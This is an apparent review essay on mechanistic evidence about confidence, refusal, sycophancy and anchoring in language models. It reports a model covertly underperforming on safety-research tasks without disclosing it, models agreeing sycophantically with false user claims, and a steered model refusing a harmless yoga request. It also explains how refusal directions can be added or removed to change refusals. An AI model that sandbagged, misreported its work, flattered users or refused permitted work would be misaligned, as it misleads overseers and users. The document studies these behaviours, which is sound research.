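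On this account, overconfidence occurs when an uncertainty mechanism fails to act, so there is no separate overconfidence mechanism to remove. Zhao and colleagues instead describe a circuit that actively raises confidence. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different models and different ways of expressing confidence, but they imply different repairs.

Strengthening the override worked well for wording and less well elsewhere:

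| How the model expressed certainty | Errors tested | Errors corrected by boosting 20 uncertainty features |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 34 | 32 |
| Answering instead of abstaining | 82 | 30 |
| Numerical score | 241 | 1 |

The researchers chose the features for their effect on words such as "might", but boosting them also corrected 30 abstention errors. This is evidence of a shared mechanism, because "I don't know" has no words in common with "it might be in the blue box". The numerical result is harder to interpret. In the numerical errors, the model gave "5" an average probability of .95, and boosting the features lowered the expected score slightly. The same mechanism may affect the score but be too weak to overcome such a strong preference, or the score may depend mostly on something else.

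The corrections also come only from cases where the model was too certain, so a boost that made it more cautious about everything would have looked like a success. To rule this out, the researchers would have to boost the features in the certain stories too, and check that the model still says "is". A second task provides some evidence against this explanation. When Qwen answered questions about what people could do, the boost made it progressively more doubtful about improbable acts, such as chopping a carrot with a sword. The boost had a smaller effect on probable acts and did not change the most certain answers.

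### From confidence to the decision to answer

People who aren't sure of an answer often decline to give one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models do the same. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. The researchers rescaled the probability of each chosen option to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also asked each model, in a separate prompt, how likely its answer was to be right. Then they repeated the questions with an option to decline.

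GPT-4o declined to answer 57 per cent of the questions. Its earlier token probabilities predicted which questions it would decline better than question difficulty or topic did. It was as likely to answer as to decline when its rescaled probability was about 77 per cent, and each further 10 points made it about 12 points less likely to decline.

Token probability and stated confidence correlated at only about .3 to .4, and each helped to predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for the other. Stated confidence was the poorer guide to whether an answer was right, so its separate link to abstention evidently reflects something else that affects the decision to answer.

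Steering Gemma along a direction built to represent confidence clearly changes how often it abstains, but it is less clear that confidence causes the change. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5 per cent at one extreme of steering to 7.0 per cent at the other. The researchers built the direction by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. The direction may therefore represent the preference for answering itself, in which case steering along it would be bound to change how often Gemma answers.

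In the same study, Gemma's activations just before it answered carried little information about whether the answer would be right, which complicates the idea that models have more of this information than they report. A probe of those activations separated questions Gemma would get right from those it would get wrong with a score of only .59, slightly below the .62 for its rescaled token probabilities. The questions were hard and had plausible wrong options, and a probe placed after the answer might have done better, as it did in Cacioli's experiment.

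### One core or several readouts?

Some of this evidence suggests that different forms of overconfidence share part of their mechanism. Features that control whether a model says "might" also affect whether it says "I don't know". In Gemma 27B, activations at a single token predicted both stated confidence and token probability, and adding either measure to the activations did not improve predictions of the other. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe both measures as partial readouts of a richer internal state. This interpretation goes slightly beyond the result, because the activations consist of several thousand numbers and could carry two unrelated signals.

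Other results are hard to explain with a single mechanism. The two measures correlate weakly, and each improves the prediction of abstention beyond what the other provides. Steering just before the answer changed Gemma's decision to answer but not its later confidence rating. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model's choice in the abstention experiment was the next token, while the rating in the other experiment came much later, after an answer that the researchers had fixed.

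A single setting for confidence also cannot easily explain models that are both too sure and too easily swayed in the same conversation. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) let Gemma 3 12B reconsider its answers to questions about the latitude of cities. The model changed 13 per cent of its answers when it could see its first answer and 33 per cent when that answer was hidden, so seeing the answer made the model more likely to keep it. Yet it gave contrary advice more weight than the adviser's stated accuracy justified. The researchers attribute these results to two separate biases that push confidence in opposite directions.

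Current evidence best fits the view that models have several readouts that draw on partly shared information and can each go wrong separately. The clearest case is stated numbers, which have their own circuit in two small models, were the worst of the three measures in Qwen3-4B, and barely responded to an intervention that repaired wording. Wording and abstention seem more closely connected. But the evidence comes from different models, and no experiment here measured all four kinds of overconfidence in one model before and after the same intervention.

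Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could subtract a vector like the one Zhao and colleagues used from Qwen3-4B, boost the uncertainty features in a separate run, and record token probabilities, stated scores, wording and abstention each time. If one mechanism controls all four measures, both interventions should shift all of them. If the measures depend on separate mechanisms, subtracting the vector should mainly change the stated scores, and boosting the features should mainly change the wording. Until someone runs this test, a developer who trains a model to state lower percentages shouldn't assume that it will also hedge more or guess less.

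### Is it the human bias?

Even if the four measures shared a mechanism, it might not be the one behind human overconfidence. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated parts of Moore and Healy's work with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. The models saw ten science questions at a time and estimated how many they could answer correctly. Like people, they tended to guess too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. But their estimates changed less with difficulty than people's do, and Xu and colleagues suggest a different mechanism is responsible.

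The models' flatter pattern could come from the same mechanism as people's, but with worse information. On Moore and Healy's explanation, someone with poorer impressions of how a test went would adjust their expectations less, so their estimates would change less with difficulty. The probe results count against this for some small models, whose activations did contain good information about accuracy, but nobody has run such probes on the three models that Xu and colleagues tested.

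Xu and colleagues also found that models were often less overconfident when they estimated their score without answering the questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o's calibration error was .306 when it answered and estimated together, and .161 when it only estimated. Miao and Ungar also separated rating from solving. But some of the benefit may come from a general drop in confidence. On college biology, which was easy for Llama, estimating without answering raised its calibration error from .050 to .171.

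The test of overplacement is less successful. To imitate a comparison with other people, Xu and colleagues told each model to act as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and to estimate its score in that role. They then computed

(estimate in the role − actual score in the role) − (estimate as itself − actual score as itself)

Suppose a model expects to score 6 out of 10 when answering as itself and 8 when answering as an expert, but scores 5 both times. Xu and colleagues subtract the first overestimate from the second, (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2, and call the result overplacement towards the expert. By Moore and Healy's definition this is underplacement, because the model ranked itself below an expert who did no better.

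The sign is easy to correct, but the "others" in this test are the same model in a different role. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their actual scores hardly changed. A low estimate for a layman may be quite accurate about real laymen. The mismatch arises because the model kept answering as well as before instead of playing the part. The test adds to the evidence that stated confidence and accuracy are partly separate, since a role can change the first with little effect on the second, but it doesn't measure the human construct. In a closer equivalent, a model would predict its own score and that of another named model on the same questions, and then both models would take the test.

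Direct comparisons of people and models provide better evidence of a difference. According to *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people were about as accurate as the more advanced models of the time but far less overconfident. People and models were similarly biased when their certainty was high, but as certainty fell, the models' bias grew sharply relative to people's. This is roughly what one would expect of a system that is assertive by default and has only a weak override. However, Mazzaccara and colleagues have shown such an arrangement in only one small model, and a person who dislikes admitting doubt might show the same pattern.

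## Whether avoidance is one mechanism

When a model gives the treaty a false date, it has also failed to abstain, so one test result can count as evidence about overconfidence or about avoidance. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, runs a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience on which a model may decline to answer. It publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

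The denominator leaves out the questions a model got right but includes those it declined. In the firm's results from October and November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. So when GPT-6.2 Astra didn't give the right answer, it guessed about six times in ten, while Gemini 4 Argon nearly always declined.

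The rate doesn't show how often users see a wrong answer. A model that gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 200 gives 118 wrong answers. A model that gets 300 right and guesses on only 20 per cent of the other 700 gives 140.

One researcher could report GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent as overconfidence, and another the remaining 41 per cent as abstention. Across models, the two scores would correlate at −1 only because each is 100 minus the other.

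A change in the rate is ambiguous too. Artificial Analysis found that the rate fell from 92 per cent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent in GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. If Astra had only become more reluctant to answer, it would probably have declined some questions it could have got right, and its accuracy would have dropped. It may be better at recognising what it doesn't know, or it may know more, which would make up for the answers it withheld. When it still guesses, it may be too sure of its answer, or it may be unsure and answer anyway. The rate can't separate these cases because it doesn't include the model's confidence in each guess.

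### What the word covers

Avoidance includes abstaining for lack of knowledge, refusing a harmful request, asking what an ambiguous question means, hedging, and doing less than was asked without saying so. The obvious remedies differ. More knowledge would reduce the need to abstain but not the need to refuse, and a clearer question would help only with ambiguity. The models' reports of their own caution were unrelated to people's judgments of how cautious the replies were, so asking the models does not help sort these behaviours.

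Psychologists use "avoidance" for behaviour that keeps a person away from something unpleasant or ends it. Someone who is afraid of dogs crosses the road when one approaches, feels relieved, and is more likely to cross next time. The human term therefore implies a motive as well as an act.

Models clearly show the outward behavior of avoidance. Developers also train them to decline certain requests, which resembles reinforcement, but that training could work whether or not a model found anything aversive. Better evidence of aversion would be an internal state that rises when a request arrives, causes the model to decline, and falls afterward. The experiments on refusal directions tested what makes a model decline, but did not look for anything like relief.

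### How people refuse

People often find refusing unpleasant in itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theory that a refusal threatens "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. To protect the other person's face, people apologise, hedge and give reasons. Someone who dislikes conflict may even agree to a request to avoid saying no.

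The researchers gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 then labelled each of the 3,200 replies by what the model did, what reason it gave and how it worded the reply. The models complied fully in 17 per cent of replies and partly in 4 per cent.

The models' refusals were mostly explicit and moralising. Most models tended to justify them by calling the request wrong, rather than by citing their own rules or an inability to help. They often offered a safer alternative but did little to soften the refusal itself. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand and found no hedges in the 77 that were refusals.

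Models therefore seem to refuse without the reluctance that leads people to soften a refusal. However, Li and colleagues compared the models with theories of how people refuse, not with people's answers to the same prompts, and a person asked to help with a crime might be just as blunt. Wording is also weak evidence about motives, because a developer can train a model to apologise or moralise.

### Refusing and judging harm

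Most research on the internal causes of avoidance concerns harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from those for harmful ones. Changing the activations along the resulting direction was enough to change whether the model refused. When the researchers added this direction to the activations, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, which it called potentially harmful.

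The direction may have produced that reply by leading the model to judge yoga dangerous, or by making it refuse and then supply a reason. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate judging from refusing by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after some fixed formatting tokens, activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. At that later point, the activations for harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled those for harmless instructions.

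Steering a harmless instruction along either the harm direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse it. So the researchers added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement, because a general push towards refusing would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is weaker, because models might also use "No" to refuse. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers replied that whether models represent declining to answer as such is an open question, and that the refusal direction may simply elicit refusal words.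 If so, the direction would keep the answer at "No" even if the model's judgement had changed.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, a newer open-weight model from OpenAI, where the harm and refusal directions have a cosine of .16. The harm judgement is the closest equivalent in these experiments to the unpleasant object that a person avoids, but a model can classify a request as harmful without finding it aversive.

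### Does a cone mean several mechanisms?

Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They describe these regions as cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every direction of the form

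r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and no λ is negative. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

A single mechanism could produce a cone. Suppose that a model's later layers trigger refusal based on how far the activations extend along a single direction g. Adding any direction at less than a right angle to g will then push the model towards refusing. Five mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 with g, and every mixture of them with positive weights will also work. The search imposed other conditions too, so this may not fully explain the cones.

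Wollschläger and colleagues found that two directions could be at right angles in one layer and still affect each other, because later layers mix them. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as representationally independent if removing either one from the activations leaves the other equally strong in every layer. Several refusal directions passed this test, and intervening on more of them had a larger effect on refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

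The researchers conclude that several mechanisms drive refusal. But they optimised all the directions to produce the same target replies, and one would also expect the effects to add up if separate signals fed into one decision. For example, one signal might respond to violence and another to illegality. Separate signals would still matter for repairs, since blocking one would leave the others in place.

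### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built directions for 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech, while others covered incomplete requests, requests the model had no means of carrying out, and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically .4 to .6, which the researchers take as a sign that the directions are distinct.

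Those cosines are hard to interpret, because ten of the 11 directions used the same set of harmless prompts for comparison. Let a and b be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt, and c the average for the shared harmless prompts. Even if the three were unrelated, meaning at right angles to each other and of equal length, the cosine between the two directions would be

(a − c) · (b − c) / (|a − c| × |b − c|) = |c|² / 2|c|² = .5

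So a value near .5 isn't evidence for either a shared mechanism or separate ones. The grouping of the directions is more informative, because a shared comparison set wouldn't produce groups. Directions for safety and content rules resembled each other more than they resembled those for incomplete requests or for requests beyond the model's abilities.

Steering along almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, chosen so that each model normally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Whichever direction they added, Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the benign ones. The researchers describe this as a single control knob. But at these strengths Gemma refused nearly everything, so any differences between the directions would have been hard to see. In Qwen-7B, the direction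 for incomplete requests had almost no effect, leaving the refusal rates at 50 per cent for harmful prompts and 47 per cent for benign ones.

The directions did change how the models refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that the model wasn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Like Mazzaccara and colleagues, the researchers broke the model's computation down into features. A small core of features was active in many kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one or a few. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests in categories unrelated to safety, so something other than that direction must contribute to those refusals.

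### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm

In November 2026, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons for not answering. For each reason, they used pairs of prompts that differ only in the part that should make a model decline:

| Reason | Prompt the model should decline | Matched prompt it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the film *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? |
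| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? (an invented title) | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? |
| Harm | Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door | Write a tutorial on how to draft a weekly meal plan |

Another model, Kimi-K3, wrote and checked the pairs. The researchers computed each direction from 64 pairs. They then steered Qwen3-4B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and tested it on 128 new pairs for each reason. A third model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

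All three directions worked in the middle layers. Adding them made Qwen abstain more on ambiguous questions and on questions about invented things, but also on questions it should have answered. Qwen already refused every harmful request, so that rate couldn't rise. Subtracting the directions made it abstain less on ambiguous questions, questions about invented things and harmful requests. Random directions had no clear effect, unlike in CogBias. Directions from unmatched prompts, which came from separate datasets, had smaller effects than those from matched pairs.

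In one example, Qwen was asked an unclear question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. Without steering, it answered that Senator Robert Dole had introduced a bill in 1940, though Dole was a teenager that year. After the researchers added the ambiguity direction, Qwen asked which bill the user meant.

The ambiguity direction also changed how often Qwen abstained for lack of knowledge, but it had no effect on refusals of harmful requests. The directions for missing knowledge and for harm each affected both of the other behaviours. In one case, when the researchers subtracted the harm direction while Qwen answered a question about who played an invented film character, it named an actress who doesn't exist instead of expressing uncertainty as before. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests might therefore lead it to make up more answers.

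This is the mixed pattern, in which behaviours are neither fully unified nor fully separable. Part of the asymmetry may arise because some behaviours are harder to change than others. Qwen refused harmful requests every time, so an intervention strong enough to change its response in a borderline case of ambiguity might be too weak to change a refusal, even if both depended on the same mechanism.

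The cosines between the most effective directions were .163 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, .190 for missing knowledge and harm, and .092 for ambiguity and harm. Random directions in Qwen's 2,560 dimensions would have cosines of about 0, give or take .02, so the overlap is probably real. It is also small, since even the largest cosine, .190, means the two directions share less than 4 per cent of their variance.

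The harm pairs are less well matched than the others because lock-picking and meal plans differ in subject as well as harmfulness. Itai and colleagues also tested the directions only on prompts of the same design, and only in two small models, Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B.

### Why another study found more overlap

Two months earlier, *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had reported cosine similarities of .70 to .79 between directions for missing knowledge and harm. The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a further-trained version of each. Each of its 213 prompt sets contained a question about an invented target, a question about a real but sensitive target with the same topic and form, and an answerable counterpart to each.

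Several differences in design could explain the gap. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models declined and counterparts that all six answered, so both of their directions include the difference between declining and answering. Itai and colleagues didn't select prompts this way, and Qwen answered some that it should have declined. Son and colleagues also report the cosine at the layer where it was highest, while Itai and colleagues compared directions from different layers, which may lower the cosine.

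Son and colleagues drew all their topics from areas where models often refuse, such as personal data and cybersecurity. One of their templates asks how to find someone's phone number. If the person is invented, a model may decline because it has no such number or because the request looks like a breach of privacy. Some of the overlap could therefore also come from safety refusals on prompts meant to test knowledge.

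The same problem affects their finding that the overlap is lopsided. Probes trained on the safety prompts classified 81 to 86 per cent of the knowledge prompts correctly, while probes trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58 to 63 per cent of the safety prompts correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on a shared component. But a probe trained on the knowledge prompts could succeed by detecting unfamiliar names, which would help little with requests about real people.

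They also report that each direction's projection onto a common direction is .92 to .95 of its length. This follows from the cosines, so it isn't further evidence. Even two orthogonal directions would score .71.

Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. In the final layers, the component common to both kinds of refusal favours words such as "sorry". The difference between the two kinds separates words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". These late differences may mostly reflect wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that, in the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for abstention mainly detected the stock phrase about a knowledge cutoff that the model was about to begin with.

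A decision to decline must also follow from some reason. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found information about harm at an earlier token than information about refusal, so it is more likely that the reason comes first, then the decision, then the wording. Separate signals for harm, missing knowledge and perhaps ambiguity could feed into a partly shared decision to decline, and the wording would then depend on the reason. This would explain why different directions can all cause refusals in different styles, and why suppressing one leaves others partly intact. However, this account is pieced together from results on different models, and nobody has traced all three steps for all three reasons in a single model.

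Hedging and quiet underperformance are harder to classify. In Qwen3-4B, the uncertainty features that made the model write "might" also made it abstain more, so hedging may belong with missing knowledge. Researchers could check this by comparing those features with the direction that Itai and colleagues found in the same model.

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent in those presented as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing less. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts, which suggests a link with refusal. However, OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and it is unknown whether this behaviour shares a mechanism with other kinds of avoidance.

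## Whether reactivity is one mechanism

If the model in the treaty example said 1874 only because the user had suggested it, the reply was reactive. A stray number in the prompt, signs that the model was being tested, or the user's distress might also have changed the answer. "Reactivity" covers all of these effects, but psychologists use the word for at least three different things.

Emotional reactivity is how easily, how strongly and for how long a person responds to a pleasant or upsetting event. Reactivity can also mean sensitivity to context, as when other people's opinions or an irrelevant number shift someone's judgement. Measurement reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by measuring it. For example, people may walk more because they are wearing a step counter. There is no obvious reason why someone who reacts strongly to emotional events should also react strongly to being measured,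 so we shouldn't assume that the counterparts of these reactions in models share a cause.

### Agreeing and flattering

Pressure from a user is one kind of context, and *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three ways of responding to it. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view. If the model answers 5, it shows sycophantic agreement, because it repeats a false claim. If it also tells the user that they are brilliant, it shows sycophantic praise. If the user says 6 and the model answers 6, it shows genuine agreement. The researchers used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion, so they didn't count ignorance as sycophancy.

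The direction for each behaviour was built from arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, mainly in the open-weight model Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about .99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their similarity was about .07, although it rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below .2 with each of the other two in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

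Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. But a single agreement signal could produce the same cosines if the model also has a signal for whether its answer is true. Call the first signal a and the second t, and suppose they are at right angles. If true and false answers are equally common among both agreements and disagreements, then apart from a constant

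genuine direction = a + t

sycophantic direction = a − t

cosine = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

In the early layers the model hasn't yet computed whether 18 − 12 is 5, so t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. A cosine of .07 requires only that t grow to about 93 per cent of the length of a. So the model may agree in the same way in both cases, while its activations also encode that one of the answers is wrong. That is still interesting, because it means agreeing with a false claim doesn't erase this information.

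The steering results have a similar weakness, because a single setting for agreeableness would have produced the same apparent double dissociation. Averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points and no other behaviour by more than 1.0. Steering away from genuine agreement changed its rate by 8.7 points and no other behaviour by more than 0.4. But before steering, the model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so a general push to agree could raise only sycophantic agreement, and a general push to disagree could lower only genuine agreement.

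The evidence on praise is better, because praise and sycophantic agreement both had room to rise. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards either one had little effect on the other. The separation was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

All these conversations were artificial, and the researchers added the praise themselves, varying it independently of whether the user was right. This keeps the direction for praise from accidentally capturing agreement too. It also means the results provide little evidence of how often praise and agreement occur together in ordinary conversations, where a model that flatters people may well agree with them too.

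Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the steering on two existing benchmarks. One asks about popular misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver's airport, and includes questions that the model may not be able to answer. Before steering, about half of Qwen3-30B's replies agreed with misinformation, so a general push to disagree would have visibly changed sycophantic agreement. Steering along the sycophantic direction changed sycophantic agreement at least 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else. Steering along the genuine direction changed genuine agreement at least 2.9 times as much as anything else. This is better evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement can change separately.

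In the other benchmark, the user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns sooner, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on how often the model reversed its position, adding 0.14 and 0.10 reversals per conversation. Neither benchmark tests flattery directly, so the evidence that praise is separate from agreement still comes mostly from the artificial conversations.

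### Facts and opinions

There may be more than one type of sycophantic agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In the factual conversations, the model corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the model counts as sycophantic if it then accepts the claim. In the opinion conversations, the model starts from a neutral position and counts as sycophantic if it then adopts the user's opinion as its own. Both kinds of conversation used the same ten phrases for the user's objection.

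The researchers trained a probe on each type and tested each probe on both types. A score of .50 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, as with Cacioli's scores.

| Model | Probe trained on | Score on factual sycophancy | Score on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | .98 | .91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | .87 | .93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | .91 | .61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | .70 | .92 |

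A probe trained on one type of sycophancy, factual or opinion, worked well on the other in Gemma but lost much of its accuracy in Llama. The steering directions for the two types had a cosine of .84 in Gemma and −.11 in Llama. In Gemma, steering with the other type's direction worked about as well as steering with the matching one. In Llama, the matching direction changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while the other type's direction changed them by 11 and 19.

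So "sycophantic agreement" seems to cover roughly one mechanism in Gemma and two in Llama. A label that names a mechanism should mark the same boundaries in different models, and this one apparently doesn't. If one correction stopped Gemma from giving in on both facts and opinions, a developer would have no reason to expect the same in Llama.

However, the split in Llama may be smaller than it looks. Llama's factual direction had a fairly weak effect even on factual conversations, and Baez and colleagues suspect that accidental features of the dataset influenced it. A poor factual direction would transfer badly even if the two types shared a mechanism. Applying one type's direction to the other type also still had some effect, though part of that could come from generally disturbing the model, as in CogBias.

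A probe trained on a mixture of both types scored .92 on each type in Llama, matching the specialised probes. This does not establish a single mechanism, because a probe can add two separate signals together.

Baez and colleagues also used the split to reduce sycophancy in Llama. With one combined direction, the lowest sycophancy rates they reached without too many unclear replies were 11 per cent for facts and 14 per cent for opinions. With two directions at separately chosen strengths, the rates were 9 and 7 per cent. The improvement on opinions may be useful in practice, but it is weak evidence for two mechanisms. The second method was likely to do at least as well because adjusting two strengths can roughly reproduce any result from the combined direction.

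### What an anchor changes

An anchor can shift an answer without any social pressure. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the circuit responsible in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. In one, the right answer is 27 days, and the prompt first mentions a slot machine that stopped on 15 or on 49. Both anchors are among the options. The control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of Xs.

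The researchers measured the anchor's effect inside the model with

m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

The anchors lowered m in every model. They also moved the average answer in the expected direction, most strongly in the instruction-tuned Qwen, where a high anchor raised it by 20 per cent of the range of options and a low anchor lowered it by 14 per cent. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the shifts were 2 and 6 per cent.

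To find the circuit, Owusu and colleagues ranked the connections between components by their estimated effect on m. They then ran the control prompt, kept the activations in the top-ranked connections, and replaced all the others with activations from the anchored prompt. The measure of success was

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m for the control prompt − m with nothing kept)

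A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit restores the whole difference between the two prompts. Across circuits of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections averaged .92 to .97, while the same method applied to whole components averaged .60 to .71. The effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components, and there may be no single "biased" component to remove.

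High and low anchors acted through mostly the same connections. The top 5 per cent of connections for high anchors overlapped by 66 to 71 per cent with the top 5 per cent for low anchors, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. A circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors, and vice versa. So the same mechanism seems to pull answers both up and down, at least in this format.

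The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared nearly as many connections, 64 to 66 per cent, but their circuits were less interchangeable. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the top 5 per cent of its own connections had a faithfulness of .92, while the same number chosen from the instruction-tuned version had a faithfulness of only .29. Two circuits can evidently share most of their connections and still differ in the ones that matter most, so a repair that works before post-training may have to be found again afterwards.

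It is less clear that the circuit is specific to anchoring. Because the anchor appears in both the prompt and the list of options, a model could simply be matching the two, much as Codex copied a useless line from its prompt. If the anchor is 49, anchoring should also make 45 a more likely answer, whereas matching should favour only 49. Both would raise the average answer. Researchers could distinguish them by leaving the anchor out of the options.

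### The part played by confidence

Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by two of them, Owusu and Feldman, that models can resist anchors when confidently wrong, while unconfident models remain susceptible even when accurate. Anchoring therefore depends on how strongly a model favours its current answer, not just on whether it knows the right one.

This doesn't require a special connection between anchoring and confidence. Suppose an anchor always lowers m by 1, and consider only the correct option and the anchor option. If m starts at 4, the probability of choosing the anchor rises from 2 to 5 per cent. If m starts at 0.5, the probability rises from 38 to 62 per cent, and the model's preferred answer changes. The same reduction has a much larger effect when m is close to zero. User pressure might work in the same way, so both could change a model's answers mainly on questions where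 it was unsure, even if different parts of the network produced the two effects.

### Two kinds of anchoring question

Psychologists induce anchoring in two main ways. They may first ask for a comparison, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then for an estimate. Or they may simply mention an irrelevant number. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models with 60 questions of the first type and 40 of the second. For comparison questions they used a standard index:

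index = |median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

People typically score about .4 to .6 on the index. The researchers counted a model as anchored on a question if its index was above .4 and the difference was statistically significant. For irrelevant numbers, they required a significant change that averaged more than 20 per cent of the original answer. A change away from the number could also count.

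GPT-4o was anchored on 37 per cent of the comparison questions and 13 per cent of those with irrelevant numbers. Qwen3-235B, which reasoned in writing first, was anchored on 33 and 5 per cent. The small Llama-3.2-1B was anchored more often by the irrelevant numbers, on 68 per cent of questions against 48 per cent for the comparisons. Across all 11 models, the two rates correlate at about .48, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

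An attempted remedy also affected the two types differently. Huang, Bie and colleagues told models to establish a standard for judging the question before giving a final answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cut anchoring on comparison questions from 38 to 19 per cent, but the rate for irrelevant numbers rose from 29 to 33 per cent. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate for comparison questions fell from 43 to 35 per cent, while the rate for irrelevant numbers rose from 35 to 50 per cent. That last increase amounts to only six questions, and the looser scoring for irrelevant numbers may have contributed to it. Still, if a single mechanism caused both types, we would expect a remedy that helps with one to help with the other.

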